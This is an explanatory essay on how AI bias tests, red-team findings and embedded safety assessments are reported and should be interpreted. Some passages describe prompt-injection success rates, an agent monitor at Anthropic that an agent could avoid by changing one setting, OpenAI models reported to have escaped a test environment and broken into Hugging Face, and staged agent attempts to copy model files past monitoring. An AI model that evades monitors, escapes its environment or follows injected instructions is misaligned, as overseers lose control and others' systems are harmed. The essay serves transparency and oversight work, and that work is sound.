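A subject received 0 if the report did not evaluate it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the team built its sample. A developer's report gets a 0 for every subject it leaves out, while a third-party study is in the sample because it evaluated something. The scores also measure detail, not quality, so a thorough description of a bad test can earn a 3.

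Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting on bias has declined, but their quarterly averages are erratic. The average score for bias reporting fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, its highest since early 2023. The last figure covers only 11 models, and the mix of companies changes from quarter to quarter. Comparisons within a single company are better evidence. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one.

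The team also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models. One, who worked for a company, said that in the current political climate bias is "something we downplay", and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but the attitude would explain why a company might stop reporting a test it knows how to run.

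Outsiders can partly make up for this, because anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias. But they tend to choose the most popular models, and they can't find out what a developer pays the people who label its data, a subject only about 8% of developers' reports discuss. Their results are also scattered over hundreds of papers and websites. Reuel and colleagues recommend shared infrastructure to bring outside evaluations together, which would help a journalist or consumer group much as a central registry of New York's hiring audits would.

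### What health-record software has to show clinicians

OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's scores on four versions of HealthBench, a public test of health-related answers. It corrected the scores on September 22 after finding that it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. The table shows one overall result per model for each version, with no breakdown by patients' sex, age or race.

Predictive tools in health-record software face stricter rules. In late 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services finalized a rule called HTI-1, which applies to government-certified software. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, although not all of them necessarily use its predictive tools.

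The rule requires developers to disclose 31 "source attributes", which The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes as standard categories of information about how a tool was built, validated and maintained. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the data behind it, and whether it uses particular demographic data. Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide the information. They must describe it in plain language and let users open it within the software.

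A doctor who receives an alert that a child may have a dangerous infection could check whether the developer intended the tool for children. This is closer to what a clinician needs than a general score for the whole tool. But knowing whether a tool uses race as an input is not enough to judge whether it works equally well for patients of different races, because a tool that ignores race can still perform worse for some of them. The description appears in the clinician's software, so the patient depends on the clinician to check it.

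The law firm Covington's summary, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), points out that the requirement covers only tools that developers supply as part of certified software. A hospital that buys a predictive tool separately may get no such description.

The same summary covers HTI-5, a proposed rule from ONC, the office in the health department that runs the certification program. The proposal would remove 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revise seven. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page on the proposal states that one revision would "fully remove" the requirements for source attributes, which ONC calls AI "model cards". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, another law firm's summary, says ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating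 AI as its reasons.

The first reason would be a good one if ONC had evidence that clinicians ignore the descriptions, because writing them costs developers money. But developers had until the end of 2024 to provide them, and the proposal was out by January 2026, which left about a year for anyone to show that they were useful. ONC could have kept the requirement while measuring how often clinicians open the descriptions and whether they then use the tools differently. In a February 27 letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the model cards to nutrition labels, which also benefit people who read them only occasionally.

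As of August 2026, HTI-5 was still a proposal, and The Regulatory Review described the change as one the government was about to make. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the change as starting the day a final rule takes effect, so in August developers still had to provide the source attributes.

### Why two fairness measures can disagree

Suppose a hospital uses software to flag patients who are likely to become seriously ill. Of its 100 patients in group A, 50 will become seriously ill, and of its 100 patients in group B, 20 will.

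| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will become ill | 50 | 20 |
| Ill patients the software flags | 40 | 16 |
| Healthy patients the software flags | 5 | 8 |
| Share of ill patients flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 89% | 67% |

The vendor can reasonably call the software fair because it catches the same share of ill patients in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of healthy patients. A doctor can just as reasonably object that one in three flags is wrong for group B, compared with one in nine for group A.

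The vendor could make the flags equally reliable by cutting group B's false alarms from eight to two. Then 16 of group B's 18 flags would be correct, which is 89%, the same as in group A. But the software would then flag 10% of healthy patients in group A and 2.5% in group B, so a healthy person in group A would be four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B.

Better programming can't remove the conflict unless it also removes the errors. If *p* is the share of a group that will become ill, *t* is the share of ill patients flagged and *f* is the share of healthy patients flagged, then the share of flagged patients who are ill is

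*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless the software never flags a healthy patient or never flags an ill one. The argument over COMPAS, which US courts used to predict reoffending, was largely of this kind. ProPublica compared how often the software wrongly labeled Black and white defendants as high-risk, and the vendor replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both.

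Applying the impact ratio from New York's hiring audits gives a third answer. The software flags 45% of group A and 24% of group B, a ratio of 0.53. That would be a warning sign in hiring, but here it mostly reflects the difference in illness. Having fewer flags leaves a group worse off if flags lead to extra care, but better off if they lead to higher insurance costs.

### One figure or several

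The best argument for a single headline figure is that people can use it. A buyer comparing ten chatbots is unlikely to read ten sets of tables, and requiring every developer to report the same figure makes it harder for each to pick its most flattering test. But the hospital's vendor could accurately report a headline figure that shows perfect equality or one that shows a large disparity. Someone has to choose the measure, partly by judging which mistakes are worse.

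*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against setting a fixed target, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, for models that people can use in ways the developer did not foresee. It recommends that companies disclose a system's context and supply chain and test it under different designs and inputs, so that others can judge its fairness once they know how it will be used. This is a good argument against a universal pass mark, but the approach is less helpful to an applicant or patient, who may never see the later judgment.

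Results for a reader's own group and use would be the most helpful, but they are the hardest to produce. Some groups are too small for a reliable figure, such as the 17 Native American women in New York's worked example, and Anthropic can't test every way a hospital or employer might use Claude. Developers and the organizations using their models therefore have to divide the work. Developers can publish results like BBQ's separately for age, race, gender and disability, which should take little extra work because they have already run the questions. The hospital or employer can then test the finished tool on its own patients or applicants, and publish the number of people and both kinds of error for each group. A report could still open with a headline figure, as long as it explains the choice of measure.

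### Which disparities people want someone to look into

Publishing more results by group would still leave the problem of which ones to put first. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues asked the public. The researchers took everyday activities from a US government survey and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a small dilemma about each, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The model then made the choice while playing 20 characters from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. The researchers defined disparity as the highest group's rate of making a given choice minus the lowest group's. If 18 of 20 female characters and 8 of 20 male characters called the nurse, the disparity would be 50 percentage points.

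They found 506 scenarios with a statistically significant disparity. The count doesn't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it and rewrote scenarios that had not produced any. But some of the patterns could matter in practice. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online form, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. An AI assistant that assumed the same of a real user might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, leaving the user with no record to support a complaint. A good score on a test like BBQ, which asks questions about stereotypes, would not rule this out, because the assistant contacting the plumber is never asked one.

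The researchers then showed 500 US adults pairs of cases, drawn from 306 of the scenarios, and asked which case in each pair should get priority for a bias review. The size of the disparity made almost no difference to their 8,010 choices for race (a correlation of 0.04) or gender (0.06), but it mattered somewhat for political ideology (0.26). Participants gave more priority to decisions with higher stakes and to cases where every character in a group had made the same choice. The top-ranked case was about socializing before a job interview, and the lowest was about extending a child's bedtime reading.

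An auditor who lists results by gap size may therefore not put first what readers care about most. The evidence is limited, because every case had already passed a test of statistical significance, so nobody had to compare a large gap with a trivial one. Participants also disagreed often. Those who saw the same pair picked the same case 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When their choices were combined, however, 70 cases stood out as higher or lower priority, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

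Alexander and colleagues advise against letting such a vote settle which disparities are harmful. Participants sometimes dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male characters to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Cases about gender identity ranked lowest overall, even though the model repeatedly portrayed non-binary characters as seeking privacy. The participants were also not representative of the public, let alone of the groups in the scenarios.

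The instructions explained that the choices came from an AI playing characters. But of the 88 participants whose written comments the researchers analyzed, 24 treated some of the choices as evidence about real people. One described liberals who ordered through an app as "too lazy". A company that publishes a disparity without explaining that it is a fault in the model could spread the stereotype the test was meant to catch.

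## What a published red-team finding must contain to be interpretable

Every model tested on a benchmark such as BBQ gets the same questions. Red-teamers mostly devise their own attacks, so their results depend much more on who did the work and how. If a bank hires a red team to test its new customer-service chatbot, and then announces that all 100 of the team's attempts to get another customer's account details failed, a customer can't tell from this how safe the chatbot is.

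### From the brief to the result

The team starts from a brief that says what to try to make the system do. The bank's brief is clear, because the chatbot either reveals someone's details or doesn't. Other briefs are vaguer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) checked some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests that an earlier study had put to chatbots. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about politics. The earlier study had presented a success rate of over 80% on these ten as a sign that OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's own rules. Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, thought that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them.

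A published finding also has to identify the exact version of the system and the setting in which the team tested it, because an attack's success rate against the same model can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat cites prompt injection tests from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In prompt injection, instructions planted in outside material mislead an AI agent. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

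The 78.6% figure is for the model without safeguards; with them, it was 57.1%. Testing without safeguards shows what could happen if an attacker got around them, while testing with them is closer to what the public will encounter. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that its jailbreak tests, which check whether the model can be made to help with something it should refuse, leave out the additional protections in the public version. The tests therefore measure only one layer of the public version's defenses.

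The bank's team might have seen only the chat window that customers see, or it might also have read the chatbot's hidden instructions. Finding nothing is better evidence of safety if the team could read everything. It is also better evidence if specialists tested for a month rather than volunteers for an afternoon. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* said that testing time often conflicts with commercial pressure to release a model quickly.

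Finally, the report needs to state how many attempts the red team made and how many succeeded. A single success proves that a weakness exists, and many red teams look for nothing more. But a success rate means little unless readers know the number of attempts.

### What 100 failed attempts can prove

If the true success rate against the bank's chatbot were 3%, each attempt would have a 97% chance of failing, and the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or just under 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the bank can rule out rates above about 3%. It can't rule out 2%, which would produce 100 straight failures about 13% of the time, or 1%, which would do so 37% of the time. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of failed attempts.

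Attackers can repeat an attack that succeeds only 1% of the time. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, so the chance of at least one success is 63%.

| Attempts | Highest plausible rate if none succeed | Chance of at least one success if the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |

Both calculations assume that the scoring is correct, that every attempt has the same chance of success, and that attempts don't affect or resemble one another. To apply the results to real use, the reader also has to assume that the team's attacks are like those the chatbot will face.

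The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show how far off the first assumption can be. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would reach 79%, but it took about 200. Some test scenarios were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts on the hard ones added little. In an extreme case, an attack that always works in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest has a 1% success rate, whether it gets one attempt per scenario or a hundred.

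Similar attempts also make a clean result less convincing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction. If *n* attempts come in families of *m* variations on the same idea, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

unrelated attempts, where *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With four families of 25 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the bank's 100 attempts are worth about 29, and the highest plausible rate rises from 3% to about 10%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

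A skilled tester usually changes each attempt in response to the last, so Kaur would count a campaign of a hundred such attempts as one trial. To know how much it can learn from a failed campaign, the bank would need to know how often the same procedure succeeds against a chatbot known to be unsafe, and how often it appears to succeed against an acceptable one. Suppose the bank initially puts the chance that its chatbot is unsafe at 50%. If campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe chatbots and appear to succeed against 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign lowers that chance to 10%. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a failed campaign lowers it only to 40%. Laboratories often have a suitable model for measuring the success rate against unsafe chatbots, but Kaur says almost none publish the result.

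By Kaur's calculations, 299 independent prompts without a harmful answer are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight public test sets in the paper has 2,100. A clean result can therefore be good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare, catastrophic ones.

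### Attempts, prompts and responses

Even exact numbers can be hard to interpret if the report doesn't make clear what the numbers count. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an old model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so the published figure doesn't give the rate that matters most to them, which is the share of responses that are harmful. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

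Comparisons can go wrong in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one was scored on a single response. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time, so the study did not show that the new method was better.

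The GPT-6 Astra card gives both a failure rate and the number of attempts behind it for an outside prompt-injection test by Gray Swan, a security company. OpenAI reports that the test used 1,810 attacks, with safeguards on, and that Astra's estimated failure rate was 8.5% across 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, so leaving out "across 15 attempts" could badly mislead a reader. Anthropic's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5 states that the model got the best result yet seen on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, but that sentence gives neither a rate nor a number of attempts.

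### Deciding whether an attack worked

Software usually judges whether each attack succeeded, because reading thousands of responses takes too long. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The others mostly relied on earlier work or left the definition to the scoring software.

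The choice of scoring software affects which attacks count as successful. In one example, a model asked for fake news writes an absurd headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A tool that searches for refusals counts this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse, but a person might decide that the headline couldn't harm anyone.

Wan and colleagues ran eight scoring tools on the same responses. For 520 responses from Meta's Llama 3, one tool gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while the researchers' own reading gave 5.0%. The first tool missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, and the second flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The two tools also ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders for safety, although one of the differences was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The cut-off affects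 the rate too. With a tool that scores from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Both models are old, and the researchers' own reading is an imperfect standard because one person did all of it. But the remedy they propose takes little effort. They recommend that a report define success, name the scoring tool and cut-off, and, where possible, check the tool against a small human-labeled sample.

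A tool for detecting harmful answers can have good overall accuracy and still make a comparison between chatbots unfair. In one example, two chatbots each give 50 harmful answers out of 100. For the first, the tool catches 38 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so the measured rate is 60%. The second chatbot looks much worse, even though the tool labels 80 answers correctly for each. Chouldechova and colleagues, whose example this follows, want researchers to report the tool's errors separately for each system.

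### What Audit Cards ask for

The checklist in *Audit Cards* covers these conditions as well as facts about the testers. It has three principles, which apply throughout a report, and six features. The researchers drew it from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, then checked 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 against it.

| Item | What the bank's report would explain | Reports with at least some of it, out of 20 |
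|---|---|---|
| Principle: justification | Why it chose these tests and measures | 18 |
| Principle: assumptions | Why the tests should predict real attacks | 12 |
| Principle: limitations | What the tests could have missed | 18 |
| Who | The testers' expertise and background | 12 |
| What | The system, the goal and when the result expires | 20 |
| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 20 |
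| Access and resources | What the testers could see, and their time and budget | 7 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the testers | 3 |
| Review and communication | Any outside review, a plain summary and a way to report errors | 18 |

"At least some" is a low standard. All 20 reports covered what the testers evaluated, but none stated when the findings would become out of date, such as after a major change to the model. Reports from the same company could also differ widely. Four Google documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2.

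The scores measure only reporting, so a company that admits nobody reviewed its work, and explains why, can get full marks for review. The low scores for access and integrity are still worrying, because they concern the facts a non-specialist could most easily use. A reader needs no statistics to understand that the company chose its own testers and gave them three days. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the researchers examined, only two called for reporting the auditors' access and resources, and only eight called for reporting on integrity.

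### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a much more detailed standard for a narrower subject. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They warn that the standard is not sufficient for red-teaming, but expect many of its 28 criteria to be useful there too. The criteria fall into six categories:

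- **Threat relevance (3 criteria):** the danger in question, the scores that would indicate it or rule it out, and an example question
- **Test construction and scoring (9):** the number and type of questions, how the answer key came about, and who or what graded the answers
- **Elicitation (3):** the model version, the safeguards, and the efforts to get the model's best performance
- **Performance (3):** the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
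- **Baseline (5):** how people performed on the same test, or why there is no such comparison
- **Interpretation (5):** the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements

Most STREAM criteria have a minimum, worth half a point, and more requirements for full credit. For the model version, a report meets the minimum if it states which versions the developer tested and with which safeguards. If the developer tested only an earlier version, full credit also requires an estimate of how that version's abilities differ from the released version's. All the information must be in one document, so that readers don't have to search for it. Like the audit card, STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a report on a dangerous model or a badly designed test can still score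 well.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three model reports from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write the standard, but they sent their scores to the companies for comment. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, fully described elicitation, or stated what results would have led to a different conclusion.

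The version of a test used can change what the results suggest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests no progress in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, later ran its harder recommended version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

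Neither team scored any card from 2026, so we can't judge current reporting from their scores. The GPT-6 Astra card does give several of the details the teams look for, including the state of the safeguards, confidence intervals for some jailbreak tests, and a warning that finding no failures does not establish safety in other settings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates companies more broadly. It found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits, but it doesn't measure how well companies report individual tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer format, offers different views for different readers, which neither of the older checklists does.

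### What to withhold

A report can meet most of these requirements without helping an attacker. It should leave out working attack instructions and any dangerous technical answers the model gave during the test. It should also leave out most questions from any test still in use. Developers may train later models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and a good score would then show only that the model had seen the questions before.

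The type of failure, its severity, the test conditions and the status of the fix are usually safe to publish. The bank could write something like this:

> In May, three experienced testers with the same access as customers ran 40 separate campaigns against the public version of our chatbot, with all safeguards on. In two of them they obtained another customer's balance, but no passwords or payment details. We changed the chatbot in June, and the testers then failed in 40 new campaigns.

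A customer can understand this, and an attacker learns nothing about how the testers did it. A reader who knows the rule of three can work out that the success rate could still be as high as about 7%. If the flaw were still unfixed, the bank could fix it before publishing, as software companies do under coordinated disclosure.

Redacted test questions can still be informative. In a sample question from McCaslin and colleagues, black-out labels replace the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but the reader can see the kind of task, the rough length of the hidden passages, and that the question is of about average difficulty. When a developer has to withhold more, the report can still earn credit under STREAM if an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, receives the details and confirms the relevant facts in the report.

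### The case for publishing more

McCaslin and colleagues cite several industries in which companies hid or distorted evidence of harm. Merck, for example, obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug was withdrawn. An AI developer could similarly withhold a merely embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. Secrecy also keeps honest experts from looking for mistakes and other developers from checking their own models for the same weakness.

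The reply is that these experts can get the details privately, and that dangerous instructions can't be taken back once they are public. The danger is greatest for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. I find this argument convincing for working instructions and dangerous technical answers. But it justifies very little of the secrecy described above, because the number of attempts, the scoring cut-off and the name of whoever paid the testers wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

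Elicitation is harder to report. Reviewers need to know how testers got the best performance out of a model, but publishing that account might help someone misuse the model or reveal commercial secrets. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing as much as possible and giving the full account to a third party, which can state publicly whether the testing followed good practice. SecureBio, which tests models before release, has published the principles it follows in every assessment, so readers who must rely on its work can at least see what standards it claims to apply.

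## Who decides what is published and what is withheld

An outside evaluator who has seen a developer's confidential material can publish only what its contract with the developer allows. Until recently this restriction mattered less, because most evaluators tested models over the internet shortly before release and learned few secrets. In 2026 some began working inside the companies, which started negotiating with them over what they could publish. New laws set a minimum for what developers must publish, with exceptions for trade secrets and security.

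### Evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The software covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid it entirely by changing one setting, a flaw that nobody testing the model from outside could have found.

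The second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, four more than planned, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the evaluators could fix weaknesses in drafts of their report. They still could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

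In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to let outside evaluators in. Altman promised them "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### From the contract to the report

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week study in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examines the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and other bad behavior in its models. OpenAI approves the Transluce employees who will do the work. They then get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests and records. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what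 OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Transluce writes the report and has editorial control over it, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings.

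Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this restriction may matter more than the redactions. Suppose Transluce discovers that one of OpenAI's tests misses half of all deceptive answers. It can publish this if the discovery comes from a released model, but if the problem appears only in an internal model, the committee will learn of it and the public won't. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this rule, since results about an unreleased model could help competitors. But a company's newest internal model may be its most capable, and outsiders have no other way to test it.

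Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has different terms. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions for its two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

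Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs. Without either, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't tell readers what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumors and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI a veto over information that was never written down.

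Employees may be reluctant to talk to assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

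By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes a social media post by Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale warn that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding. It isn't yet clear who is right about the agreement, but Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, the public might have learned of the problem only from a thin report months later, if at all.

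### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure. To see how they differ, suppose an evaluator stages 100 harmful actions by AI agents inside a company, and the company's monitoring software misses 20 of them.

| Level | What the public might read |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place |
| A statement | The evaluator assessed the company's monitoring software in May |
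| A summary report | The software caught most harmful actions but had important gaps |
| A detailed report | The software missed 20 of 100 staged actions, with the methods, the evidence, the limits of the test and any recommendations the company has not yet followed |

Publishing nothing protects the company most. It keeps attackers from learning about gaps in the software and competitors from learning how it works, and it spares the company embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could make companies more willing to host evaluators, and the company could still fix its software. But nobody outside could judge the assessment or press the company to act on it.

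They say that a statement that an assessment took place, even without its results, provides a little assurance, since it at least prevents assessments from happening entirely out of public view. For non-specialists, though, such a statement could be worse than none. A customer who reads that independent experts have assessed the software may assume that they approved of it, when the experts found that it missed one harmful action in five.

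A summary is easier to read than a detailed report, but someone has to decide whether 20 misses out of 100 are "important gaps" or "minor limitations", and readers can't check that judgment. A detailed report lets other experts check it and explain the results to everyone else, but it is more likely to expose a weakness or a trade secret, and it takes more work from the evaluator and the company's lawyers.

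Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every three months, from evaluators who stay at the company continuously. Companies often change their internal models, monitoring and permissions, so a year-old report may no longer be accurate. Continuous assessment would also make it harder for a company to choose when it is assessed. When each assessment is at the company's discretion, as METR's first one at Anthropic was, companies may invite evaluators mainly when they expect good results. Every published report could then be accurate while the reports together gave an overly favorable impression, as New York's published hiring audits may.

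Evaluators who are permanently based at a company may come to share its staff's outlook over the years. Charnock et al. therefore suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings periodically.

### When a redaction matters

Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and indicate whether any redaction was material to the report's conclusions. In the example, the company might remove the name of its monitoring software. The evaluator could call that redaction immaterial, because the name doesn't affect how many actions the software missed. But if the company removed the fact that all 20 missed actions were attempts to copy the model's files, the evaluator would have to call the redaction material, which would tell readers that something important was missing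 but not what it was.

An evaluator's statement that a redacted passage doesn't change the conclusion is a sensible safeguard that takes little effort and is easy for non-specialists to use. It lets them read on without wondering whether the redaction hides something that would change the result. It would be better still if the evaluator also said whether the missing evidence made the results look better or worse, so that readers would know whether to be more or less worried.

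The statement is only as reliable as the evaluator who makes it, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Charnock and colleagues recommend several protections:

- evaluators disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest
- they wait for a period before taking a job with a developer they have assessed, or with a competitor
- their payment never depends on the result
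- the developer promises not to sue them for honest work within the agreed scope

Some of these measures are standard for financial auditors and bank examiners, but they are harder to apply in AI because so few people have the necessary skills. Excluding everyone who has ever worked with a major developer would leave hardly anyone to do the assessments, so Charnock and colleagues put more weight on disclosing conflicts of interest than on forbidding them.

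Lawyers may also want less put in writing because a court may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes or incident reports once a company shares them with an evaluator. A company that fears this may refuse to share the documents, leaving the evaluator with nothing from them to publish or redact.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

After Amodei and Altman made their promises in September, outside experts quickly responded with conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that sets out some of them. Apollo Research published its own on September 30 in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators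 lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. Earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

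According to these people, the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can include what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. This can lead to arguments and redactions.

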